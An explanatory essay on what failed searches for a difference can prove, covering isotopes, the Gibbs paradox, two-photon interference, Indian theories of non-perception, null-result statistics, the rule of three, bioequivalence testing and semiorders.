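Soddy studied one such pair, radium and a product of thorium called mesothorium-I. *The Complexity of the Chemical Elements—I*, his lecture in Scientific American, describes the work. He dissolved the chlorides of both together with barium chloride, let part of the solution crystallise, and repeated this many times. A chloride that crystallises even slightly more readily than another builds up in the crystals. The proportion of radium to barium rose several hundredfold, but the proportion of radium to mesothorium-I did not change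 measurably.

Barium is chemically very similar to radium, so its removal showed that the procedure could separate similar elements. The failure to separate the other pair was therefore evidence that those two were even more alike. Two other chemists had written in 1907 that separating radiothorium from thorium was "remarkably difficult, if not impossible". Soddy went further and concluded that radium and mesothorium-I were chemically "not merely like, but identical". The biography *Soddy, Frederick* quotes the German chemist Otto Hahn, who admired Soddy's courage in saying so.

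In a 1913 review, which *Elements and Atoms* reproduces, Soddy counted over forty distinct substances in ten places of the periodic table. Chemical analysis alone would have distinguished only ten, but measurements of radioactivity revealed differences among substances in the same place. He called substances that share a place "isotopes", from the Greek for "same place".

Soddy also argued that chemists learned something from being unable to separate two substances. They could easily separate thorium from every other element they knew. If a substance called ionium stayed with thorium through all those procedures, it had to behave as thorium does in each of them. Chemists therefore knew the chemistry of ionium in detail without ever having a pure sample.

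Isotopes would be much harder to notice among elements that are not radioactive, but Soddy's theory led to a prediction about lead. A uranium atom weighs about 238 units and turns into lead by losing eight helium atoms of 4 units each, which leaves 206. A thorium atom weighs about 232 and loses six, which leaves 208. Ordinary lead has an atomic weight of about 207.2. If it is a mixture of isotopes, lead from uranium ores should be lighter and lead from thorium ores heavier.

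Richards and Lembert (1914) tested this at Harvard in *The Atomic Weight of Lead of Radioactive Origin*. They turned each sample into very pure lead chloride, then measured how much silver it took to remove the chlorine to find how much lead had been combined with the chlorine.

| Source of the lead | Atomic weight |
|---|---|
| Uraninite, North Carolina | 206.40 |
| Pitchblende, Bohemia | 206.57 |
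| Carnotite, Colorado | 206.59 |
| Thorianite, Ceylon | 206.82 |
| Pitchblende, England | 206.86 |
| Common lead | 207.15 |

Further purification did not change these values, and a radioactive sample had the same ultraviolet spectrum as common lead, apart from traces of other metals. Soddy confirmed the other half of the prediction with lead from thorite, a Ceylonese mineral that contains a lot of thorium and hardly any uranium. This lead was 0.26 per cent denser than common lead, which implied an atomic weight of 207.74 if the atoms of both took up the same space. Otto Hönigschmid in Vienna then measured its atomic weight as 207.77.

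Richards had been looking for such differences since 1887. He had compared copper from Germany with copper from Lake Superior, and calcium from Vermont with calcium from Italy. Two of his colleagues had tested iron from a meteorite. None of these comparisons revealed a difference, so Richards and Lembert thought lead was probably exceptional. They listed chlorine among the elements whose atomic weight seemed constant.

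Five years later the British physicist Francis Aston examined chlorine with a mass spectrograph, which gives atoms an electric charge and bends their paths with electric and magnetic fields. The paths of heavier atoms bend less, so atoms of different weights strike a photographic plate in different places. In *The Constitution of the Elements*, Aston (1919) reported chlorine atoms of weights 35 and 37. He noted in *Isotopes and Atomic Weights* that there was no trace of a line at 35.46, the accepted atomic weight. So no chlorine atom had the weight that chemists had assumed. An average of 35.46 requires about 3.3 light atoms for every heavy one, and Aston judged the lines from the lighter atoms to be three or four times as intense.

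The earlier comparisons had missed this because they could detect only a difference between one sample's average and another's. Chlorine has nearly the same mixture of isotopes everywhere, so its average hardly varies. Samples from different places did match, but any chemist who inferred from this that the atoms within a sample were alike was wrong. Aston's own measurements also failed to detect some isotopes. He wrote that carbon and oxygen "appear" perfectly pure, but in 1929 other researchers found rare heavier isotopes of both.

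In the second part of his lecture, published in Scientific American as *The Complexity of the Chemical Elements—II*, Soddy said that atomic weight was no longer a constant of nature and that a chemically pure element was no longer a uniform kind of matter. An element's place in the periodic table was still linked to its chemistry. That place corresponds to the electric charge on the atom's nucleus, which is the same for all isotopes of an element.

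Even this surviving claim is only approximately true. Heavier water molecules evaporate a little less readily, and the proportion of heavy oxygen in water vapour varies slightly with temperature, so researchers can use it to infer past climates. The chemical differences are large for hydrogen, whose heavy isotope weighs twice as much as the common one. Soddy also suspected that some atoms might have the same chemistry and weight but differ in the structure of their nuclei. He said this difference would be "completely beyond our present means to detect" among stable elements. Hahn found an example among radioactive elements in 1921.

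### Ties in the evidence

In 1890 a chemist could have proposed either that every lead atom weighs 207.2 units or that lead is a mixture of atoms whose different weights average 207.2. No result known at the time favoured either hypothesis. Philosophers call two theories *empirically equivalent* if they have the same observable consequences. Some have argued that every successful theory has an empirically equivalent rival, so evidence can never determine which theory is true.

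The American philosophers Larry Laudan and Jarrett Leplin replied in 1991 that theories match in evidence only relative to the instruments and background knowledge of a particular date. The seminar slides *Larry Laudan and Jarrett Leplin* (2020) set out three premises:

1. What people can observe changes, for example when somebody builds a new instrument.
2. A theory usually needs additional assumptions, called auxiliaries, before it yields a prediction.
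3. Scientists add auxiliaries and abandon them as they learn more.

Lead fits all three. The hypothesis that lead is a mixture predicts heavy lead in thorium ore only when combined with the fact that thorium decays into lead by losing six helium atoms, which nobody knew in 1890. Aston's spectrograph then let scientists observe the weights of the different atoms in a sample.

Laudan and Leplin also argued that evidence can favour a theory without being one of its consequences. Aston's discovery that neon has atoms of weights 20 and 22 does not follow from any hypothesis about chlorine. But the discovery made chlorine more likely to be a mixture, because it supported a general theory of isotopes that applied to both gases.

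Acuña and Dieks (2013), in *Another Look at Empirical Equivalence and Underdetermination of Theory Choice*, accept most of this reasoning but deny that it removes the problem. They think it shows that scientists have ways of breaking a tie, which may not succeed in a given case. Their example is a pair of theories about light and motion. Hendrik Lorentz held that light travels through a motionless ether and that objects moving through it contract. Einstein's special relativity has no ether but makes the same predictions, so a more accurate clock or ruler cannot show which theory is correct.

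Worrall (2009), in *Underdetermination, realism and empirical equivalence*, draws a distinction that clarifies the critics' point. Two theories are data equivalent if they both fit the results obtained so far, like two objects that no test has yet told apart. They are empirically equivalent, which is a much stronger condition, if they share every observable consequence. The two hypotheses about lead were only data equivalent. Laudan and Leplin give a good reason to expect that later tests will often distinguish theories of that kind, but a weaker reason to expect this of theories like Lorentz's and Einstein's.

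Some theories posit a difference and also imply that nobody could ever detect it. Einstein began his 1905 paper on relativity with a magnet and a loop of wire moving towards each other. The current in the wire depends only on their relative motion, but physicists who believed in the ether explained it differently depending on whether the magnet or the wire was moving through the ether. Spekkens (2019), in *The ontological identity of empirical indiscernibles*, finds a rule behind Einstein's complaint and traces it to Leibniz. The rule is that if a theory implies that two situations really differ but that no observation could distinguish them, physicists should replace it with a theory in which they are the same situation.

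That rule would not have misled anyone about lead, because no theory in 1890 implied that a difference in the weights of lead atoms could never be detected. Spekkens defends the rule as an inference to the best explanation, so it gives a reason to prefer one theory but does not prove that theory true.

### The Gibbs paradox

A better instrument corrected a mistake about isotopes. In one case from thermodynamics, the physics of heat and work, better equipment changes the answer even though the earlier answer was not wrong.

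The case concerns entropy, a quantity that rises when a system loses some of its capacity to do work. When n moles of an ideal gas spread into twice their original volume at a constant temperature, their entropy rises by nR ln 2, where R is the gas constant, about 8.31 joules per mole per kelvin. Suppose a wall divides a box into equal halves, with n moles of argon on the left and n moles of neon on the right, at the same temperature and pressure. When someone removes the wall, each gas spreads through the whole box, so the total increase in entropy is

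ΔS = nR ln 2 + nR ln 2 = 2nR ln 2.

With one mole of each gas, the entropy increases by about 11.5 joules per kelvin. If both halves contain argon, atoms still cross in both directions, but the entropy does not change.

The American physicist J. Willard Gibbs pointed out in the 1870s that the increase does not depend on which two gases are used. If the neon were replaced with gases more and more like argon, the increase would remain 11.5 joules per kelvin however slight the difference became, and then drop to zero when the gases were the same. It seems strange that a tiny difference should have the full effect.

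In *The Gibbs Paradox*, Jaynes (1992) argues that Gibbs had already explained this and that later physicists overlooked the explanation. A change in entropy measures the work needed to restore the original state. "State" here means a short list of quantities that an experimenter measures or controls, such as temperature, volume and chemical composition. To restore the original state after argon and neon have mixed, someone must return the argon to the left and the neon to the right, which takes work. After argon has mixed with argon, putting the wall back is enough, since nobody requires each atom to return to the side it came from. The sudden drop to zero comes from this change in what "restore" means.

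To illustrate the point, Jaynes imagines that argon has always had two varieties, A1 and A2, which are alike except that A2 dissolves in "whifnium", an element nobody will discover until the next century. If a chemist today happened to have pure A1 on the left of the box and pure A2 on the right, she would notice nothing when she removed the wall. She would say that the entropy had not changed, and every prediction she based on this would be correct.

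A chemist in the next century can put a whifnium piston in the box. A2 passes through it but A1 does not, so A1 pushes the piston as it expands and does work equal to nRT ln 2, where T is the temperature. A second piston, made of "whafnium", lets A1 through and stops A2, and yields the same amount of work. With one mole of each variety at 300 kelvin, the total is about 3,460 joules, enough to lift a 10-kilogram weight 35 metres. If she lets the gases mix without the pistons, she can no longer get this work, so she says their entropy has risen by 2nR ln 2.

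The two chemists can therefore assign different entropy changes to the same process, even if every atom follows the same path in both cases. Jaynes says neither is wrong, because entropy depends on which variables an experimenter chooses to measure and control. The later chemist can ignore whifnium and use the old value, which still works for experiments without the new pistons.

But someone could fool the earlier chemist by secretly using the pistons in her laboratory. She would see heat from the surroundings turn entirely into work while the argon ended up just as it had started, which would look like a violation of the second law of thermodynamics. The chemist who knew about whifnium would see that the argon's entropy had risen by as much as that of the surroundings had fallen. But someone who knew that A2 itself had two varieties could fool this second chemist in the same way. Jaynes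 concludes that the second law forbids only decreases in entropy that people can produce reliably by manipulating the variables they have chosen.

Like Putnam's two liquids, A1 and A2 differ from the start. But the entropy depends on the experimenter, and so does whether she may treat the two gases alike. The earlier chemist may treat them alike for anything she can do in her own laboratory, but not to calculate how much work a better-equipped person could extract.

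According to *The Gibbs Paradox and Particle Individuality* (Dieks, 2018), physicists now largely agree that the thermodynamic version of the paradox is not mysterious. The drop is sudden because, in a given situation, people either can separate two gases or cannot. Physicists still argue about the version in statistical mechanics, which calculates entropy by counting the possible arrangements of the molecules. Many textbooks appeal to quantum theory, in which swapping two identical particles does not produce a new arrangement. Jaynes thinks the appeal is unnecessary, since the chemist described earlier is right to use zero even though her atoms are of two kinds.

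Quantum theory does change the puzzle in another way, by making separability a matter of degree. Two particles can be in states so similar that no device could reliably sort them. The mathematician John von Neumann showed in 1932 that the entropy of mixing falls smoothly to zero as the states become more alike. Physicists describe how alike two states are by their *overlap*, which is 1 if the states are the same and 0 if a perfect test could always distinguish them.

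### Can an experiment show that two particles are alike?

The history of isotopes suggests a general argument. In *Can You Prove Two Particles Are Identical?* (2008), the American writer Eliezer Yudkowsky has an imaginary philosopher called Bob make it. Every experiment on two electrons responds to certain features, such as mass or charge. We can always imagine another feature that none of our experiments responds to, or a difference in mass too small to measure. Bob concludes that experiments can fail to find a difference but can never establish that there is none.

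Yudkowsky replies that Bob would be right "in any classical universe", but that in ours some experiments give different results depending on whether two particles are the same. This is because of how quantum theory calculates probabilities. It assigns each way an event can happen a number called an amplitude, which can be positive, negative or complex, and the square of the amplitude's size is a probability. There are two rules for combining amplitudes:

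- If two processes lead to the same final state, add their amplitudes and then square the result.
- If they lead to different final states, square each amplitude and then add the results.

Suppose two particles end up in two places, one in each. If the particles are different, "particle 1 here and particle 2 there" is a different final state from the reverse. If they are exactly alike, there is only one final state, so the first rule applies.

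In 1987 the physicists Chung Ki Hong, Zhe-Yu Ou and Leonard Mandel published a well-known experiment of this kind with photons, the particles of light. Two photons reach a half-silvered mirror at the same time, one from each side. Each photon is equally likely to pass through or bounce off, and each side of the mirror has a detector. The physicists measured how often both detectors registered a photon.

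1. The amplitude for a photon to pass through is 1/√2, and the amplitude for it to bounce off is i/√2, where i is the square root of −1. The square of the size of each is ½.
2. For one photon to reach each detector, either both must pass through or both must bounce off.
3. The amplitude for both to pass through is 1/√2 × 1/√2 = ½. The amplitude for both to bounce off is i/√2 × i/√2 = −½.
4. If the photons are fully distinguishable, these are different final states. The probability of a joint detection is (½)² + (½)² = ½.
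5. If the photons are exactly alike, the two processes lead to the same final state. The probability is (½ − ½)² = 0, so both photons always leave on the same side.

Now suppose the photons are only partly alike, with overlap c. Quantum theory lets us treat the second photon's state as a combination of two parts, one that matches the first photon and one that is fully distinguishable from it. The probabilities of the two parts are c² and 1 − c². The matching part never produces joint detections, and the other part produces them half the time, so

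P(joint detection) = c² × 0 + (1 − c²) × ½ = ½(1 − c²).

For example, if two photons differ only in polarisation, the direction in which a light wave vibrates, their overlap is the cosine of the angle between their polarisations. At 30 degrees the overlap is about 0.87 and its square is 0.75, so the probability of a joint detection is ½ × (1 − 0.75) = 0.125.

| Angle between polarisations | Overlap squared | Joint detections per 1,000 pairs |
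|---|---|---|
| 0° | 1 | 0 |
| 30° | 0.75 | 125 |
| 60° | 0.25 | 375 |
| 90° | 0 | 500 |

The detectors register only that a photon has arrived, not its polarisation, but the number of joint detections depends on whether the polarisations match. Hong, Ou and Mandel varied the arrival times instead, by moving the mirror slightly. Joint detections almost disappeared when the photons arrived together, and returned when one was late by more than about a tenth of a trillionth of a second.

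For electrons, the two amplitudes are subtracted instead of added. When the electrons are in matching states, the probability of a joint detection is then (½ + ½)² = 1, so they always leave on different sides. Yudkowsky points out that this does not affect the main argument, since the result still depends on whether the particles are alike.

### What the experiment can support

The experiment does answer part of Bob's argument. In an ordinary comparison, a poor instrument makes things look the same. A blurred photograph of twins, for example, hides whatever might distinguish them. In the two-photon experiment, a badly aligned mirror or a mistimed photon makes joint detections more frequent, so the photons look different. Broken detectors would also produce no joint detections, but the experimenter can check for this by delaying one photon and seeing whether joint detections return.

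The experimenter also does not need to list every feature in which the photons might differ. Suppose each photon carried a tiny serial number that some possible measurement could read. Two photons with different numbers would have an overlap of 0, however small the digits, and would produce joint detections half the time. The same would be true of two permanent kinds of photon that differed in some other way. As in the original Gibbs paradox, the slightest difference has the full effect.

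Bob can still say that photons might carry labels that make no difference to the amplitudes. One reader of Yudkowsky's essay raised this objection, and Yudkowsky answered that the observed universe would then be "a lie". In his view, the fundamental reality is combined states of many particles, not separate particles with their own identities. Another reader pointed out that some versions of quantum theory give particles definite positions at all times. In the best-known of these, which David Bohm published in 1952, one could in principle follow two electrons along their paths and say which was which, although the predictions are the same as those of ordinary quantum theory.

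So the experiment supports "there is no further difference" only with the help of quantum theory, including the assumption that a particle's quantum state describes it completely. That assumption is an auxiliary in Laudan and Leplin's sense. A great deal of evidence supports the rules about amplitudes, but Bohm's theory agrees with that evidence too. Spekkens's principle gives a good reason not to believe in labels that nobody could ever detect, since a theory without them makes the same predictions, but this reason is weaker than the proof that Yudkowsky's title suggests.

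Measurements also have limited accuracy. Physicists report the *visibility* of the effect, which is the fraction by which joint detections fall below the level for distinguishable photons. In the ideal case it equals the overlap squared. Real visibilities are below 1, because no apparatus is perfect and no two photons match perfectly in timing, colour and direction. Suppose an experimenter finds 10 joint detections in 1,000 pairs, where distinguishable photons would give 500. The visibility is 1 − 10/500 = 0.98. If the mismatch were entirely in polarisation, the angle between the two photons' polarisations could be as large as 8 degrees. Or about 20 of the 1,000 pairs could contain two different kinds of photon, while the rest matched perfectly. The result puts a limit on the difference but does not show that it is zero.

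Chemistry provides much broader evidence that electrons are alike. Two electrons of the same kind cannot be in the same state, so at most two fit into the lowest level of an atom, with opposite spins. Lithium has three electrons, so the third has to occupy a higher level, from which it is easily lost. If electrons came in two kinds, the third could join the others in the lowest level, and lithium would not be the reactive metal that it is. The periodic table, which led chemists to think that all atoms of an element were alike, is therefore good evidence that all electrons are alike.

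When physicists call particles "identical", they mean that the particles are of exactly the same kind, not that they are in the same state. Two photons with polarisations 30 degrees apart are still identical in this sense, because an experimenter can rotate one polarisation to match the other and make the joint detections disappear. Atoms of neon-20 and neon-22 are not identical, because no such adjustment turns one into the other.

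Two "identical" photons are still two particles. Two enter the apparatus, and a detector that can count photons registers two on the side where they leave. As with Black's magnetic poles, people can know that there are two without being able to say which is which. A single photon would never produce a joint detection either, so the absence of joint detections is evidence that the photons were alike only if the experimenter knows there were two.

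## How much a failed search for a difference proves

A *null result* is a test outcome that reveals no difference. How much it proves depends on whether the test would have revealed a difference if there had been one. Soddy failed to separate radium from mesothorium-I, which was good evidence that the two substances were chemically alike. Richards failed to find a difference between two samples of copper, but this did not show that all copper atoms weigh the same, and copper has two stable isotopes.

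### Seeing that something is not there

Indian philosophers in the seventh century debated a similar question, how a person knows that there is no pot on a table. As Yao explains in *Non-cognition and the third pramāṇa* (2011), Īśvarasena treated the mere failure to perceive a thing, whatever it was, as a source of knowledge in its own right. His student, the Buddhist philosopher Dharmakīrti, held that people infer the pot's absence from seeing the empty table. He objected that failing to perceive a thing proves its absence only if the thing is perceptible and all the conditions for perceiving it are in place. Ghosts were supposed to be imperceptible, so someone who sees no ghost in a room cannot tell whether one is there.

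Gaṅgeśa, who wrote around 1320, belonged to the rival Nyāya school, which held that people literally see absences, but he nevertheless used much the same condition. According to Beaulieu's *Gaṅgeśa on Absence in Retrospect*, Nyāya philosophers counted an object as perceptible if the person would have seen it had it been there. Failing to see a pot in the dark therefore does not show that the pot is absent. Gaṅgeśa extended the idea to memory. Someone who is asked whether a colleague came to a talk, and does not remember her there, may infer that she did not come, but only if he would have remembered her. An earlier Nyāya philosopher, Udayana, gave the example of a man who says that he searched a temple *very carefully* for someone and did not find him. His listener can infer that the person was not there.

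In *A Re-Examination of Imperceptibility in the Case of anupalabdhi* (2022), Miao asks how anyone applying this rule can establish that an absent object is perceptible. Dharmakīrti's commentator Dharmottara took "perceptible" to mean that the object is present along with everything else needed to perceive it, such as light, which seems to exclude absent objects.

The same problem arises when we ask whether a test would have detected a difference it has never found. The usual solution is to try the test on a known difference. Someone who wonders whether she would have noticed a pot on the table can put one there and look. Soddy's removal of barium from radium served this purpose, and so does delaying one photon in the two-photon experiment. But such a trial only shows that the test detects differences like the known one, and for some suspected differences, such as the presence of a ghost,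 we have no known example to try.

### The weight of a null result

Dharmakīrti's rule divides failed searches into those that prove absence and those that prove nothing. Most tests fall in between, and we can use probability theory to measure how much evidence their null results provide. Suppose a test reports either "difference" or "no difference", and we want to compare the hypothesis that two things are the same in some respect with the hypothesis that they differ in it by a stated amount d.

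1. If the things are the same, the test may still report a difference by accident. The probability of this is the *false alarm rate*, so the probability of a null result is 1 − false alarm rate.
2. If the things differ by d, the test reports a difference with a probability equal to its power against d. The probability of a null result is therefore 1 − power.
3. By Bayes's theorem, the rule for revising probabilities in the light of evidence, the odds of one hypothesis against another after a result are the odds before it multiplied by the ratio of the two probabilities of that result.

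So a null result multiplies the odds in favour of "same" by

(1 − false alarm rate) / (1 − power).

The table uses a false alarm rate of 5% and supposes that the two hypotheses were equally probable before the test.

| Power against d | Factor in favour of "same" | Probability of "same" afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1 | 50% |
| 20% | 1.19 | 54% |
| 80% | 4.75 | 83% |
| 99% | 95 | 99% |

The first row is the case of the ghost, where the test reports a difference equally often whether or not there is one, so its result leaves the odds unchanged. In the third row the power is 80%, which many researchers aim for, and a null result is fairly modest evidence for "same". If the probability of "same" started at 10%, a null result would raise it to about 35%. A reported difference is stronger evidence, because it is 16 times as likely if the things differ by d (80%) as if they are the same (5%).

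Several null results can provide stronger evidence than one. Two independent tests with 80% power give a factor of 4.75 × 4.75, or about 23, which raises the probability that there is no difference from 50% to 96%. But the factors can be multiplied only if a difference that escapes one test is no more likely to escape the next. For example, Richards could have repeated his comparison a hundred times without learning whether the copper atoms in a single sample differed in weight.

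The formula also clarifies the slogan "absence of evidence is not evidence of absence". In 2009 the American philosopher Elliott Sober examined the slogan by comparing how probable an observation is under competing hypotheses. His central example was fossils of a form intermediate between two species, which are more likely to be found if the species share an ancestor. If finding such a fossil is evidence for common ancestry, then not finding one must be evidence against it, though perhaps very weak evidence. Suppose the chance of finding one is 1% if the species share an ancestor and 0.1% if they do not. A find would favour common ancestry by ten to one, while an unsuccessful search would favour separate ancestry by 0.999/0.99, or about 1.01 to one. The slogan is therefore false if taken literally, but the evidence from a failed search like this is so weak that ignoring it will hardly ever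 lead to a mistake.

Brewer, in *When Should Absence of Evidence Be Evidence of Absence?*, argues against the view that missing evidence counts only when people had good reason to expect it. Scientists who study the distant past often appeal to missing evidence although they never had much chance of finding any. Brewer thinks they are right to do so, because it gives them a framework for investigating related hypotheses. Under the formula, missing evidence counts if the chance of finding evidence was higher on one hypothesis than on the other, even if it was low on both. These scientists can therefore have some evidence, but only very little. Brewer may well be right about why such evidence is worth pursuing, but that may give little reason to believe the hypotheses being investigated.

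### Different by how much?

A test's power, its chance of detecting a difference, is greater for large differences than for small ones. Suppose someone tosses a coin n times to find out whether it is fair. The proportion of heads will vary around the coin's true chance of heads. If the coin is fair or nearly fair, the standard deviation, a measure of how widely the proportion varies, is about 1/(2√n).

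To keep the false alarm rate at 5%, she calls the coin biased only if the proportion is more than 1.96 standard deviations from one half in either direction. If she also wants 80% power, the true chance has to lie 0.84 standard deviations beyond that cut-off, which puts it 2.8 standard deviations from one half. If d is the coin's distance from fairness, then

d = 2.8 × 1/(2√n), so n = (1.4/d)² ≈ 2/d².

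It takes about 200 tosses to distinguish a coin that lands heads with probability 0.6 from a fair coin. If the probability is 0.51, it takes about 20,000. A difference one tenth the size takes a hundred times as many observations to detect.

Now suppose she makes 200 tosses and gets a null result. How much this favours a fair coin over a biased one depends on which biased coin she considers.

| Rival hypothesis: chance of heads | Power of 200 tosses | Factor in favour of "fair" |
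|---|---|---|
| 0.51 | 6% | 1.01 |
| 0.55 | 29% | 1.3 |
| 0.60 | 81% | 5 |
| 0.65 | 99% | over 100 |

She has good evidence that the chance of heads is not 0.65 and almost none that it is not 0.51. "The test found no bias" leaves out this difference, so it is better to report the range of values that the tosses do not rule out. If 104 of the 200 tosses were heads, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.45 to 0.59. This interval contains the values that a test with a 5% false alarm rate would not reject.

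Medical researchers have often ignored this advice. Altman and Bland (1995), in *Absence of evidence is not evidence of absence*, warned readers of the BMJ, a British medical journal, against misinterpreting results that are "not significant", the usual term for a null result at the 5% level. Studies with such results may have been too small to exclude important differences, a point Alderson (2004) repeated in a BMJ editorial with the same title.

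Altman and Bland soon replied that papers in that same issue had made the mistake. One of their examples in *Confidence intervals illuminate absence of evidence* (2004) was a trial of adenoidectomy, the removal of tissue at the back of the nose, to prevent ear infections. The researchers concluded that the operation was not effective, but their 95% confidence interval was compatible with a reduction of 18 percentage points in the risk of further infections. They had been looking for a reduction of 25%, and a smaller benefit could still matter to a child who keeps getting earache. *A review of high impact journals* (Hemming, Javid and Taljaard, 2022) found that the same kind of misreading was common in reports of randomised trials.

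### The best possible test

An examiner who finds no difference may wonder whether a cleverer test would have found one. If each observation comes from one of two sources with known probabilities, mathematics sets a limit on how well any test can do. The limit depends on the *total variation distance* between the sources. If P(x) and Q(x) are the probabilities that the two sources give to outcome x, then

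TV(P, Q) = ½ Σ |P(x) − Q(x)|,

where Σ means that we add up the differences for all the outcomes. The distance is 0 if the sources have the same probabilities and 1 if no outcome can come from both. It is also the largest gap between the probabilities that the two sources give to any one event.

Suppose one die is fair, so it shows each number with probability 1/6, and another is loaded, so it shows six with probability 1/4, one with probability 1/12 and every other number with probability 1/6. The probabilities differ by 1/12 for six and by 1/12 for one, so the distance between the dice is half the sum of these differences, or 1/12.

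Suppose that someone picks one of the two dice by tossing a fair coin, rolls it once and shows an examiner the number. The examiner knows both sets of probabilities. Her best strategy is to name whichever die makes that number more probable, so she should say "loaded" for a six and "fair" for a one. The other numbers don't help, and she may as well guess. Her chance of being right is

½ Σ max(P(x), Q(x)) = ½(1 + TV),

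because the larger of two numbers is half their sum plus half the gap between them. For the dice this comes to 54%. For a single toss of a coin that is either fair or has a 0.6 chance of heads, it is 55%. Better equipment or more thought cannot improve on this, since the calculation already assumes that the examiner knows everything except which source she has.

The total variation distance also limits a test's power, which can exceed the false alarm rate by at most that distance. With one toss and a 5% false alarm rate, the power against the 0.6 coin is at most 15%, and a null result favours "fair" by a factor of at most 0.95/0.85, or about 1.12.

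More observations help, but there is a limit to how fast. Srivastava (2026), in *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*, a paper about testing AI systems, proves that after m independent observations the distance is at most

1 − (1 − TV)^m.

In the proof, the two sources run side by side, linked so that their outcomes agree as often as possible without changing either source's probabilities. They disagree on each occasion with probability TV, so they agree on all m occasions with probability (1 − TV)^m. When they do, an examiner who sees the outcomes cannot tell which source she is watching.

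For ten tosses of the two coins the bound is 0.65, which means an examiner can be right at most 83% of the time, but the best she can actually do is about 63%. The bound is loose here because either coin can land heads or tails, so even a toss on which the linked coins disagree gives her little evidence. In some other cases a single outcome identifies the source because only one source can produce it, and the bound is then exact.

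### Differences that rarely show

Two things can behave alike in almost every case and very differently in the rest. In 1994 the American mathematician Thomas Nicely reported that Intel's Pentium processor got certain divisions wrong. Intel estimated that the fault affected about one in nine billion random divisions, and on the rest the chip gave the same answers as one without the fault.

If two things differ on a share ε of cases, a random trial misses the difference with probability 1 − ε, and m independent trials all miss it with probability

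(1 − ε)^m.

For example, if two things differ on 1% of cases, 100 random trials will all miss the difference with probability 0.99^100, or about 37%.

This leads to a convenient rule for trials that have all gone well. Suppose that m trials have produced no failures, and we ask how high the failure rate could be before such a run became surprising, in the sense of having a probability of only 5%:

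1. Set (1 − ε)^m = 0.05.
2. Take natural logarithms: m ln(1 − ε) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.
3. For small ε, ln(1 − ε) is close to −ε, so mε ≈ 3 and ε ≈ 3/m.

Statisticians call this the *rule of three*. After 300 trials without a failure, the failure rate could still be as high as 1%. In terms of the earlier formula, a test of 3/ε trials has 95% power against a failure rate of ε. If its false alarm rate is zero, a run without failures favours "never fails" over "fails at rate ε" by 1/0.05, or twenty to one.

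Supporting a claim of less than one failure in a billion at this confidence level takes about three billion trials without a failure. A computer that checks a million divisions a second would finish in 50 minutes, but testing aircraft this way isn't feasible. Aviation authorities want catastrophic system failures to be rarer than about one per billion flight hours, and a thousand aircraft flying ten hours a day would take more than 800 years to complete three billion hours.

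Engineers therefore argue for such low rates indirectly. If three separate systems would all have to fail together, and tests show that each fails less than once in a thousand hours, the chance that all three fail in the same hour is less than one in a billion, provided that they fail independently. Three thousand hours of testing for each system could support the individual failure rates, but not the assumption of independence. A single fault that disables all three systems once in a million hours would make the true rate a thousand times higher than one in a billion, and the tests would almost certainly miss it.

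The calculation also assumes that the trials are random samples of the cases that matter. Srivastava gives the example of a self-driving car that its makers tested mostly in good weather, and a customer who lives where it always snows. If the chance of snow on each test drive was one in a thousand, there is a 61% chance that the testers saw none in 500 drives. The rule of three applies only to drives like the ones tested, so its result wouldn't cover this customer's drives.

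Intel said a typical spreadsheet user would meet a division error from its Pentium chip once in 27,000 years. IBM, which sold computers containing the chip, said it could happen every 24 days, because the numbers people actually divide are not random.

### Agreeing on a margin

No finite number of trials can show that a failure rate is zero or that a coin is perfectly fair. Someone may also be sure in advance that two things differ at least slightly. Leibniz thought this about any two leaves, and it is reasonable to think it about a coin's chances of heads and tails. The hypothesis "exactly the same" then starts with a probability of zero, and no null result can raise it. But people usually need only that any difference is too small to matter.

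Equivalence testing is designed to show that any difference between two things is small enough to ignore. The examiner first chooses an *equivalence margin*, the largest difference she is willing to ignore. She then assumes that the true difference is at least that large, and rejects this assumption only if the data count strongly enough against it. This reverses the burden of proof in an ordinary test, which treats two things as the same unless the data show that they differ.

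Generic drugs have to pass such a test. A generic contains the same active substance as the original brand, but may have different inactive ingredients or a different coating, which can affect how much of the substance reaches the blood. In a typical study, volunteers take both products at different times while researchers measure the total amount absorbed and the highest concentration in the blood. For each measurement, they calculate the ratio of the generic's average to the brand's, with a 90% confidence interval. Regulators normally accept the generic as "bioequivalent" if the whole interval lies between 80% and 125%. The upper limit is 125% because that equals 1/0.80, which makes the result the same whichever product's average is divided by the other's.

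Three imaginary studies show how this differs from looking for a difference and failing to find one.

| Study | Estimated ratio | 90% interval | Ordinary test | Equivalence test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 100% | 75–133% | No difference found | Fail |
| Medium | 96% | 90–103% | No difference found | Pass |
| Large | 95% | 93–97% | Difference found | Pass |

The small study estimated no difference between the products, but it was so imprecise that the generic might deliver a quarter less than the brand. The large study showed that the products differ, but by an amount within the margin. A small, careless study helps a company make its product look the same as the brand under an ordinary test, but will probably fail an equivalence test.

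A pass is also stronger evidence than an ordinary null result. A generic whose true ratio is exactly 80% passes no more than 5% of the time. If the study was large enough for a perfectly matched generic to pass 80% of the time, a pass favours "perfectly matched" over "delivers 80%" by at least 16 to one. The ordinary null result, from a study with 80% power, gave only 4.75 to one.

The margin depends on what the drug is for and how much harm a difference would do, so statistics cannot determine it. European regulators narrow the range to 90–111% for drugs where a slightly wrong dose can be dangerous. For some drugs whose absorption varies a lot from one dose to the next, they allow the highest concentration to range from about 70% to 143%. The same two sets of measurements can therefore count as equivalent for one drug and not for another.

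### Matches that do not carry over

When a test gives an outcome for each object individually, and "same" means having equal outcomes, objects fall into classes that don't overlap. Matching within a margin may not produce such classes, because A can match B and B can match C even though A and C do not match.

Economists ran into this problem when they studied preferences. They generally assumed that if a person is indifferent between x and y, and between y and z, then she is indifferent between x and z. W. E. Armstrong was one of the first to deny this, in 1939. The best-known counterexample comes from Luce (1956), in *Semiorders and a Theory of Utility Discrimination*. As Suzuki recounts in *Prolegomena to Threshold Utility Maximiser's Preference Logic* (2010), Luce imagined someone who prefers coffee with one cube of sugar to coffee with five. She is given 401 cups, the first with one cube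 and each later cup with a hundredth of a cube more than the one before, so that the last has five. She cannot taste a difference of a hundredth of a cube, so she is indifferent between any cup and the next. If indifference carried over from pair to pair, she would also be indifferent between the first cup and the last, but she prefers the first.

Luce proposed a kind of ordering, the *semiorder*, that allows for this. In the version that Dana Scott and Patrick Suppes later gave, a preference is a semiorder if it meets three conditions:

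- Nobody prefers a thing to itself.
- If someone prefers w to x and y to z, then she prefers w to z or y to x.
- If she prefers w to x and x to y, then for any z, she prefers w to z or z to y.

Scott and Suppes proved that, for a finite set of things, a preference meets these conditions exactly when we can give each thing x a number u(x) and find a fixed threshold δ such that

she prefers x to y if and only if u(x) > u(y) + δ.

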